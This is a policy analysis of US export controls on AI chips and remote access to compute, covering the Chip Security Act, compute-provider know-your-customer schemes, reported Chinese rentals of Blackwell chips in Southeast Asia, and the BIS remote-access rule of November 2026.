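| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Built-in limits on links between chips; approval of a training run by several parties |

These ratings are Ansari's own judgements from published work, and Ansari chose the lower rating where sources disagreed. The rating for software location checks was probably too low by the end of 2026, since Nvidia's customers were already using a production system. Built-in off-switches are still much further from being ready. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common as new chips replaced old ones.

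### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal, the Chip Security Act, is much more modest. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its own version 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the central terms of the committee's version of the Act. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must provide a reliable way to verify whether the chip has gone to a prohibited destination. It can be hardware or software, such as a reply-time check, or a programme of periodic audits at the data centre. The Commerce Department chooses which of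 these to require and needs to require only one.

Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion. The Commerce Department would study further safeguards and could waive some requirements if they threatened American competitiveness.

With this flexibility, the Act's effect depends heavily on what the department chooses. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, so a data centre might know when to expect them. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but the department could still require surprise visits. Rehman also thinks a year is too long. The year is a maximum, and judging by Nvidia's tool, the department could probably require location checks on newer chips sooner.

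By early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last committee leader whose approval it needed agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. People familiar with the negotiations told her that the text had changed little, but Congress had not released the final version. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century.

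The Act would not let anyone switch a chip off. Foster, one of its sponsors, told reporters he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). That bill would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

### Would these controls make chips less secure?

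Nvidia has summed up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The objection is partly about security. A thief or hostile government that obtained the signing key for a remote off-switch might be able to shut down thousands of data centres at once. If researchers broke the encryption protecting the switch, the manufacturer might have to replace the hardware, because it can't always update a circuit after the chip leaves the factory.

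A chip that reports to an outside server also raises concerns about surveillance, because it reveals something about its owner, who may not trust whoever runs the server. A Malaysian bank or ministry might reasonably ask why an American company should know what its data centre is doing. If enough customers objected, they would buy from someone else, and the United States would lose the sales and the resulting influence. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the question of whether such controls would preserve trust in American technology.

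Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it requires neither a kill switch nor spying. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's performance, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The fund concludes that the Act forbids such features, but the clause only prevents officials from using this Act to demand them. A company could still add a switch voluntarily, and Congress could require one in a later law, as Foster intends.

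On surveillance, supporters point out that a reply-time check shows the server only which chip replied and how long it took, not the owner's data or code. According to a commentary in the Washington Examiner, companies would only have to detect and report possible diversion, and wouldn't have to hand over customers' information. An owner who didn't want any outside connection could accept audits instead.

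These answers are good for a simple location check but weaker for Fleet Intelligence, which also sends Nvidia data about the condition and configuration of a customer's machines. The program only reads data and can't disable the chip, but Nvidia learns far more from it than from a reply time.

Neither reply helps much with licences to operate. A chip that stops working when its licence expires has a built-in off-switch, and someone has to control that switch. Ansari thinks the politics of remote shut-off are harder than the engineering, because countries that import chips are unlikely to accept a switch controlled by the US government. Researchers have suggested that several governments could share the key so that none could use it alone, but nobody has worked out the details. For now, the security objection is a strong reason to keep location checks separate from off-switches, but it does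 little to justify rejecting the checks themselves.

### Counting chips to verify an agreement

The same tools could help governments check on each other. If two rivals agreed to limit the training of very large AI models, each would need evidence that the other was complying. Chips are the obvious thing to check, because they are much harder to copy or hide than software.

A reliable count of them gives a ceiling on training. The most operations a country's chips can perform is

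number of chips × peak rate × time

Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s and no other AI chips. At their peak rate, they can perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 30 days, so they would need at least 117 days to reach 10^27. Inspectors who trusted the count would know, without reading any code, that the country could not have completed a training run of that size in a month.

It is hard to make sure that a count of chips is complete. Ansari notes that inspectors can sometimes detect nuclear material at a border because it is radioactive, but chips give off no such signal. Monitoring factories helps count new chips but does little to find those already hidden.

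Ansari proposes that governments build up to a treaty in three stages. In the first, each country would regulate the compute providers in its territory. Providers would identify their customers, keep records of large jobs and refuse customers who broke the rules. Governments would agree on common standards and review each other's performance, as they already do for money laundering through the Financial Action Task Force.

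In the second stage, pairs of countries would add controls on the chips. They would check where the chips were, restrict exports and use chips that could prove cryptographically what software they were running. Two countries such as the United States and China could start with a few commitments and learn whether the checks worked.

The third stage is a treaty among many countries, with an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors would compare a registry of chips with what they found in data centres, and monitor electricity use for signs of sites that nobody had declared. Chips would count their own operations. Developers would also have to prove what they had trained, and one way of doing this would work as follows:

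1. During training, the chip regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model.
2. It computes a short digital fingerprint of each copy and stores it or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
3. Inspectors later choose some chips at random and collect their fingerprints.
4. They rerun parts of the declared training on computers that both sides trust, and check that the results match.

This kind of proof would let inspectors check how a developer used its chips without the developer having to publish its model. Ansari rates it as requiring R&D, because researchers have not yet shown that it is secure or that it can handle the largest training runs. Ansari argues that it is enough for tampering with the chips to leave traces that inspectors can find, even if the chips can't prevent it. Nuclear inspections use the same standard.

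Time may be a bigger problem. Ansari expects the third stage to take six to eight years or more. Governments can require new features in chips only while a few companies in cooperative countries make nearly all of the advanced ones, and Ansari estimates that this could end between about 2032 and 2036. By these rough estimates, work that began in 2026 would finish between 2032 and 2034 at the earliest, which would be too late if the change came around 2032.

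Adding equipment to existing chips might be faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers sealing a chip and a small trusted processor inside a tamper-proof case. It estimates one to two years for development and another year to produce and fit the cases. Nobody has yet built such a case and tested it against a government that wanted to open it. An agreement in the next few years would therefore have to rely mostly on inspectors visiting data centres and counting chips, which they can already do.

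## Controlling access through compute providers

Compute providers can already cut off a customer at any time, which gives them the equivalent of a built-in off-switch for chips, a technology that may be years away. If governments could get providers to use this power, they would have some control over a chip for as long as it runs. Providers' ability to cut off the right customers depends on what they can find out about them.

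### What a provider knows about its customers

A provider learns a good deal just by running its business. It needs a name and a means of payment before it can send a bill, and the bill records which chips the customer had, how many, and for how many hours. Its engineers also watch power use and network traffic to keep the machines healthy. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of several. They sorted the information by whether providers already collect it and how easily a customer could falsify it:

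| Information | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, card details, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours used | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, by running the job differently, which probably slows it |
| How busy each chip is | Some do | Partly, in the same way |
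| The customer's code and data | No | Does not apply |

A provider therefore has much better evidence of how much computing a customer buys than of who the customer is.

A cloud provider can ask customers what their computing is for, but it can't easily check the answer. It can see some clues without looking at the customer's code. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, with heavy traffic among them and little to the outside world. A company that runs a finished chatbot exchanges data with its users all day, and its chips may be less busy at night.

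Software can detect these patterns. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 jobs. But researchers in such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves, in more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data centre, and nobody tried to disguise a job. Even a 5 percent error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, and 10 of them are training runs that the customer should have reported. A classifier that errs 5 percent of the time would flag about 50 other jobs along with those. Heim and colleagues suggest using classifiers only to choose which customers to question.

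Resellers create another gap, because the provider may never deal with the firm that uses the chips. A provider also cannot see what its customers rent from its competitors.

### How renting compares with selling

In late 2023 BIS asked the public how it should treat rented computing power. Heim and Egan (2023) compared controls on chips with controls on renting in their reply, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. Lennart Heim was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, and Janet Egan was at Harvard.

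They argue that controlling who can rent chips is more precise than controlling exports. A few advanced chips in China would add little to what Chinese developers can already do, but regulators have to be suspicious of even small sales because a buyer could combine many shipments into one powerful cluster. A cloud provider can let a customer use 50 chips and refuse it 50,000.

Renting out chips also gives authorities more information about their use than exporting them does. An exporter checks its buyer once, at the sale, and then has no reliable way of knowing who uses the chip. A provider can check its customer's identity throughout the contract and see how much computing the customer uses. The decision to rent can also be reversed, whereas Heim and Egan found no mechanism for changing how a chip is used after export.

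Nvidia's location tool has since narrowed the difference in visibility, although it doesn't let anyone stop a chip from running. A more serious weakness is that the comparison sets what exporters can do against what providers *could* do. A provider with a five-year contract loses money if it discovers that it should refuse its best customer. Most of the advantages of renting are therefore theoretical unless a law requires providers to check their customers and someone verifies that they do.

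Ending a rental stops future computing, but it doesn't take back a model the customer has already trained. Training produces a file that the customer can download and run elsewhere, so a government that acts a week after a training run finishes is too late to keep the model from the customer.

### Four roles for a provider

Governments already require private companies to carry out some checks on their behalf. Airlines, for example, must maintain security plans, keep passenger records, verify passengers' identities and refuse to let some of them board. Heim and colleagues propose four similar roles for compute providers.

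As a *securer*, a provider protects the models on its machines from theft. Large providers already have guards, locked buildings and network defences. Heim and colleagues consider these good enough against opportunistic thieves but almost certainly inadequate against hackers working for a state.

As a *record keeper*, a compute provider logs who used how much computing power and when. This is the easiest role, since providers already keep such records for billing. After an accident or a crime, investigators could use the records to trace the developer responsible.

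A provider acting as a *verifier* also checks whether customers' claims are true. If a developer claims that it trained several small models, the provider can compare that claim with how the developer used its computing power. But the provider can't confirm which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a required safety test, without looking at the developer's code or data.

As an *enforcer*, the provider limits or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules. It could also withhold a large cluster until the developer proves it has notified the government. Providers routinely close accounts, so this needs no new technology. Blocking one model while leaving the rest of the account open is much harder, because the provider doesn't see what is running.

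All four roles assume that the provider is independent of its customer, but Google trains models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in developers that use theirs. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest spot checks, whistleblower protection and perhaps licences for providers. The problem also arises with Chinese customers, since Alibaba and Tencent are large compute providers themselves and can pass the computing power they rent on to others.

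### Know-your-customer checks above a threshold

Banks have to establish who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapt that system to computing. Small customers would notice nothing, because the full checks begin only when a customer's use approaches a threshold. In their reply to BIS the same two researchers supported 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's order. The scheme would work roughly as follows:

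1. The government sets a threshold and reviews it regularly, since developers learn to train equally good models with less computing.
2. The provider adds up each customer's use and sets warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.
3. Before reaching the threshold, the customer supplies proof of incorporation, the names of its directors, and the identity of everyone who controls it or owns at least 25 percent. It also explains in general terms what the computing is for, and who will use it if the customer plans to sublet.
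4. The provider checks these answers against official registries and lists such as the US Entity List. It also looks for signs of a hidden connection, such as unexplained funding or large flows of data to a country of concern.
5. It reports high-risk customers to the government and refuses those that the rules exclude. If a customer reaches the threshold without completing the checks, the provider ends its access.
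6. For accepted customers, it keeps records and watches for changes, such as a sudden increase in use or a pattern that doesn't fit the stated purpose.

Egan and Heim would bar firms on the Entity List from renting computing power above the threshold without a licence. They opposed a ban on all Chinese customers, partly because a government could quickly impose one later if necessary.

The history of banking suggests that writing these duties into law is not enough. American banks largely ignored a reporting law between 1972 and 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Both reports and customers' efforts to avoid them then rose sharply.

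### Metering a customer's use

To apply a threshold, a provider has to convert its bills into operations:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak rate that the job achieves. The provider can assume a typical value or, if it has suitable tools, read counters on the chips. The other three numbers come from the bill and the manufacturer's specifications.

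Take a customer that rents 758 H100s for 90 days. (That is the smallest number of H100s that exceeds the legal limit of 12,000,000 TPP in the November 2026 rule.) Each has a peak rate of 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 90 days are 7,776,000 seconds. At 40 percent utilisation,

758 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about 2 percent of 10^26. The customer would have to run the chips for more than ten years to reach the threshold.

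To get there in 60 days, a developer would need about 48,000 H100s. Heim and Egan calculated that renting them would cost at least $350 million at 2023 prices. A provider could hardly overlook an order of that size, since in 2023 anyone who wanted more than about 512 chips usually had to negotiate for them.

The formula gives an upper limit on any single training run, because a customer may divide its rented hours among many jobs. Egan and Heim note that developers also run experiments, so their total use can be two to four times what the final training run needs. A provider that counted every hour towards one model would sometimes raise a false alarm.

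### Splitting work to stay below the threshold

Suppose the developer with 48,000 H100s wants to avoid the checks. It rents them from one provider for 20 days, saves the unfinished model, and continues with a second provider and then a third. Each provider records about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 50 percent warning, although the three have supplied 10^26 in total.

Heim and colleagues propose measuring the rate of computing as well as the total. Any of the three providers could then calculate that a cluster of 48,000 H100s would reach the threshold in two months, and start the checks on the first day.

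But developers can also divide up a rate. Five unconnected data centres with 700 H100s each would all stay below the November 2026 limit while supplying 3,500 chips in total. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), but that helps only if someone knows about the link. Spreading a single training run over distant sites is inefficient because the connections between them are slow, but experiments and finished models are easy to spread.

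Bank customers used the same trick, known as *structuring*, when banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. They made several smaller deposits, sometimes at different banks, and Congress eventually made this a crime.

To catch a firm that splits its computing between providers, the providers would have to compare customers. Antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other, and customers would object to providers sharing their details. Heim and Egan suggest *private set intersection*, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. It would identify a firm that rents from both under its own name, but not one that uses a different shell company for each contract, unless the providers had first traced the shell companies' owners.

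### What Chinese firms have rented

Most of what is publicly known about these rentals comes from a few newspaper investigations, and some of the figures have changed in the retelling.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the INF Tech case, in an article that The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2025) listed on 13 November 2025. According to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, the server maker Aivres sold 32 Nvidia racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, which would make 2,304 in total. Only the chips' computing power reached China, although PC Gamer wrote that the chips themselves "made their way to China". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* places them with an operator in Jakarta and adds that INF Tech,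 which develops AI for finance and health, was not on the Entity List.

Tan considers 2,300 chips enough to adapt an advanced model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. The gap appears smaller under the formula. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at 40 percent utilisation INF Tech's chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 18 months. Doing so in 90 days would take roughly 14,300 chips, about six times as many. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the first warning would have come after about nine months, and the rental could have continued unless the checks found something else.

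The usual account of Tencent's deal is less accurate. Tan writes that Tencent arranged to use 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider for $1.2 billion. Barron's had reported the deal by 19 December 2025, when Asianet Newsable summarized its story in *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* (2025). Barron's identified the provider as Tokyo-based Datasection and relied on an unnamed person for Tencent's involvement. The 15,000 chips were for Osaka and Sydney together, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*.

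Most of the 15,000 chips were B300s, not B200s. Lee and Chen report in *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster* that Datasection ordered 10,000 of the newer B300s for Sydney. That leaves about 5,000 chips for Osaka, which matches the number of B200s in a news item carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The $1.2 billion figure comes from the Financial Times. According to the passage quoted in Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI chips*, the contracts cover "a significant portion" of the 15,000 chips, so Tencent has access to fewer than 15,000, and the exact number is unknown.

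The deal also shows how a reseller can obscure the customer's identity. Almost all of Datasection's revenue from AI infrastructure, 30.5 billion yen in the year to March 2026, came through an intermediary called NauNau Japan, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. Datasection cites confidentiality and describes the final customer only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. An official with access to Datasection's accounts would find NauNau's name but would still have to ask who was using the chips.

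ByteDance's plans are larger. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report of 12 March 2026 that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. Aivres, the supplier in the Indonesian case, was to provide the servers. The systems would contain roughly 36,000 B200s and cost more than $2.5 billion. At 40 percent utilisation, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 36 days. The Journal was describing a plan, and Aolani may have installed fewer chips.

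Much less is known about Alibaba's use of chips in Southeast Asia. Tan gives no number of chips and doesn't name the provider. Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Those rentals are separate from the suspected diversion.

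The best available estimate of the total comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It projects that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh cites these figures from Nikkei Asia in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The November 2026 rule could make the second projection obsolete, but if the first is even roughly right, renting is too large a channel to leave out of chip export policy.

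### The American proposal of 2024

When CSET studied the question in 2023, American providers did not have to record where their customers were or which chips those customers could use. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required providers to check their customers. It drew on an order that President Trump signed in 2021 to combat hacking from rented servers, and on President Biden's 2023 AI order.

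Under the proposal, American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identities of every foreign customer and its owners. They would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model with potential for malicious hacking. The department could have made providers restrict access for an account or a whole country, but only where it found a pattern of such hacking. It could not have stopped a customer from training a model merely because someone might misuse it later.

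In 2023, before the proposal appeared, the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of company executives who advise the president, criticised the planned identity checks. According to Heim and colleagues, the committee argued that the checks would do little to stop hackers, would harm privacy and would make American providers less competitive.

The complaint about hackers is plausible, since a criminal who rents a server for an afternoon can supply a false name and a stolen card. Cost was another worry. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that compliance with financial-crime rules cost American and Canadian institutions $56.7 billion in 2022. They reply that checks that apply only above 10^26 operations would affect only a few customers, each spending hundreds of millions of dollars. This is a good defence of their own scheme but not of the department's proposal, which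 covered every foreign customer, however small.

The proposal would also not have covered the rentals described above. Indosat, Datasection and Aolani are not American companies, and according to the reports they rent out chips in their own data centres rather than resell an American service. A Chinese firm could have avoided the checks by moving to a provider like these, while Amazon and Microsoft bore the cost.

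The department does not appear to have issued a final rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for reporting large training runs. In May 2026, Tan still described the cloud as a largely unregulated channel. BIS acted in November 2026 through its power over chip exports, which also covers foreign data centres.

### What the checks cost in privacy

Heim and Egan say that controls on renting chips require no sacrifice of privacy, because providers already collect the necessary data for billing. This is true of data on how many chips a customer uses and for how long. But a customer that shares these figures for billing hasn't agreed to let a government see them, and a rival could learn a good deal about a company's plans from the size of its training runs.

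The checks also require new information. Egan and Heim's list includes the birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of a company's owners and key staff. Their scheme does not require customers to show anyone their code or data, which would be much more intrusive.

Foreign customers have more reason to worry, because American law lets the government collect intelligence about foreigners from American cloud companies. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the government ordered Microsoft to give access to more than 42,000 accounts. China's intelligence law of 2017 requires Chinese companies to help the state when it asks. Either government can demand more information if providers know more about their customers. Tan thinks Chinese firms probably already prefer data centres outside the United States for this reason. European courts have twice struck down agreements on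 sending personal data to America, so even allies might resist a rule requiring providers to report their companies to Washington. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report an allied country's customers to that country's own government, which would share some of the information.

Technology may eventually reduce the conflict. In *confidential computing*, hardware encrypts a job so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and the same hardware can issue a signed statement about what ran. A developer might use that statement to prove how much computing a training run consumed without revealing the model. The H100 has the necessary circuits, but nobody has fully tested this use in commercial data centres. Until someone does, confidential computing mainly makes it harder for a provider to see what its customers are doing.

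A high threshold keeps costs down by confining the full checks to a few large companies, but it is also the easiest kind to avoid by splitting work. To catch a developer that splits its work among three providers, all three have to watch customers below the threshold and compare what they find. Heim and Egan therefore recommend that the government collect figures on smaller users every six months, by region. These regional totals reveal little about any one customer, so they can't identify a developer that is splitting its work. Providers would have to compare named customers to do that, and most of those customers would have done nothing wrong.

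## How US export law moved from shipped goods to remote access

When the firm in Shanghai logs in to the Malaysian company's servers, no chip crosses a border. For years BIS told companies that its rules therefore didn't apply. In 2009 it advised that export law does not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the November 2026 rule, describes the 2009 advice as widely cited guidance for cloud computing in general.

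BIS gave similar advice about data. If a customer exports files it keeps on a rented server, or the results of a job it ran there, BIS regards the customer, not the provider, as the exporter. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software companies, relied on this advice when BIS was considering controls on rented computing power. SIIA argued that providers can't see what their customers do, so the customers should be responsible for complying.

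All this advice concerned the provider. It didn't settle whether a company needs a licence to sell chips to a provider when it knows that a Chinese firm will rent them. BIS built most of its later controls around that sale.

### What "for an entity" meant

The relevant words, "for an entity", first appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the October rule that also changed the performance measures. From 17 November 2023, an exporter needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the chips were for an entity with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5.

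Chips that Alibaba orders for its own subsidiary in Singapore are plainly for Alibaba, and chips that the Malaysian company orders because Alibaba has agreed to rent them arguably are too, much as a developer might build a warehouse for a particular tenant. But National Law Review notes that the rule didn't expressly define "for an entity" to include computing power delivered as a service. Many companies assumed that such services weren't covered. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, partly to serve customers in China.

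BIS itself seemed undecided about whether its rule covered rented computing power, judging by the public question on the subject that Heim and Egan answered in December 2023. If BIS thought it had just restricted the largest rentals, it might have said so when it asked. But BIS could also have believed that the rule covered some rentals and wanted advice on the rest.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

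The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the much broader AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended mainly on the destination. BIS wanted to regulate the worldwide spread of both large groups of chips and the most advanced AI models, so the rule also controlled the unpublished weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

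The Diffusion Rule regulated rented computing power partly by setting conditions for data-centre operators approved in advance by the Bureau of Industry and Security. An approved operator needed permission to train one of these models as a rented service for a company headquartered in a country that was not on a list of close American allies. It could adjust an existing model for such a customer if the work took no more than 25 percent of the operations used in the original training. An American company with the broadest kind of approval also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

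These limits never had practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told staff not to enforce it, as Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports.

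The withdrawal left exporters unsure whether BIS had also suspended its 2023 requirement for the most powerful chips, because the Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement into the new worldwide system. BIS probably didn't intend this confusion. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS had to issue guidance in 2026 to confirm that the requirement still applied worldwide.

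In May 2025, BIS issued guidance in place of the abandoned rule. It warned exporters that they might need a licence if they knew a provider would use their chips to train AI models for companies from arms-embargoed countries, and knew the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This covered rentals directly, but exporters would rarely know that much about a model before it was trained. BIS also told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 8,000 H100s if 20,000 draw about 25 megawatts.

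The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule but gave no date, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. In the meantime, it addressed remote access only in particular cases. In January 2026, for example, it made checks against unauthorised remote users a condition of the H200 licences for China. A Chinese firm that rented chips in Malaysia needed no such licence.

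### The bill that would cover remote access directly

Some members of Congress thought BIS needed a new law. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025. He told the House that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, which gave China "a real tool to sidestep" them, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026.

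The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote access the way it controls exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The House version defines remote access, roughly, as a foreign person using an item under American jurisdiction over a network, from a different location. Officials would no longer have to show that anything had moved or changed hands. The Senate version defines remote access more narrowly, so the two chambers would have to agree on a text.

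On 18 November 2026, WilmerHale reported that the bill had not become law. It will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Supporters often attach stalled bills to the annual defence bill, but the agreement committee leaders reached on 3 December was for the Chip Security Act. That Act deals with where chips are and gives BIS no power over rentals.

### What sets off the November 2026 rule

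The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access without waiting for Congress. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that departments had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

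Following an executive order, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "super intelligence", or SI, wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". The change has no technical meaning, since "advanced SI semiconductors" are the AI chips that the bureau already controlled. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that their performance limits stay the same.

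The central provision, § 744.24, applies to anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre abroad. They need a licence if they know that the data centre provides, or will provide, covered companies with access to more than 12,000,000 *aggregate TPP*, which is the total TPP of all the chips those companies can use.

National Law Review calculates how much hardware that takes:

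| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each | Number needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Only the computing power available to covered companies counts towards the limit. A data centre with 10,000 B200s could rent 300 of them to a Chinese firm without exceeding it. WilmerHale's account suggests that BIS would add up the computing power of several Chinese customers, so two firms with 200 B200s each would together exceed the limit. The length of the contract doesn't matter, so a Chinese firm that rents 334 B200s for a week is over the limit, while one that rents 333 for five years is under it, even though the second firm could perform about 4.7 × 10^25 operations at 40 percent utilisation.

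Most of the rentals that reporters have uncovered far exceed the limit. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia are almost seven times the limit, and the 36,000 that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia are about 108 times.

### How the limit compares with the Diffusion Rule's

The Diffusion Rule let a customer buy up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The new limit is about 45 percent of that. WilmerHale calls the new limit notably low and expects it to affect more companies.

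The two figures measure different things. The Diffusion Rule's allowance covered chips that a customer bought in a year, so a Malaysian company that used its full allowance for three years would have had 80,700,000 TPP. The November limit applies to the computing power that Chinese and other covered companies can use at any one time, and it doesn't grow from year to year.

The Diffusion Rule would also have restricted many companies with no ties to China. A data centre in India with no covered customers would have needed a licence or an exception for a large order, whereas § 744.24 doesn't limit how many chips it can buy. The new rule is much stricter about renting to Chinese firms but gives most other foreign buyers more freedom. BIS has formally rescinded the rest of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

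### Linked sites and indirect customers

BIS adds together the computing power of *linked data centres*, separate sites whose networks let them share resources and work as a single pool. A provider therefore can't avoid the limit by dividing one large service among them. A digital connection is enough to link sites, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Unconnected sites count separately. If a provider rented 200 B200s at each of two linked sites to the same Chinese firm, the total would be 14,400,000 TPP and the provider would need a licence.

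The rule covers the same companies as the 2023 rule, those from Macau and the 22 countries in Country Group D:5. It also covers indirect access, so a Singaporean company counts if it trains AI models for a Chinese firm or supplies models to one. This closes an obvious loophole, in which a Chinese developer hires someone else to rent the chips and then takes delivery of the finished model. But it could also apply to a Singaporean developer that builds a model for the general market and later sells it to one Chinese customer. How much trouble this causes will depend on what BIS expects a data centre to know about its customers' business.

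Before it ships the chips, the seller has to find out much of this by getting information about the data centre's checks on its customers. BIS will decide licence applications case by case.

### The exception for recommender systems

A company does not need a licence for computing power that a customer uses only for a *commercial recommender system*, as long as someone reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems rank or suggest products, services or content, such as videos in a feed or items in an online shop. BIS says they don't pose the same threat to national security.

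The exception could matter a great deal to companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, which need large numbers of chips to rank videos and products. But it excludes any system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software, even if the system also makes recommendations, according to Greenberg Traurig. A tool that chooses ten products qualifies unless it also writes a sentence about why the customer might like each one.

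A provider probably couldn't check this without reading the customer's code. The customer could train a language model on the same chips at night, and the usual evidence that it hasn't will be its promise and a report to BIS.

### When a data centre changes what it does

The November rule also applies after the chips have shipped. Suppose the Malaysian company obtains 1,000 B200s under a licence to serve a local bank. A year later the bank leaves, and the company wants to rent the chips to ByteDance. The chips would stay in the same building, but BIS treats the change from a permitted to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer, so the company needs new permission.

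This requirement applies to whoever has the chips, even a company that took no part in the original shipment. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that sellers must tell recipients about it.

BIS set separate terms for data centres already over the limit when it published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule's effective date or "face future export restrictions". By my count, the deadline would be 17 February 2027.

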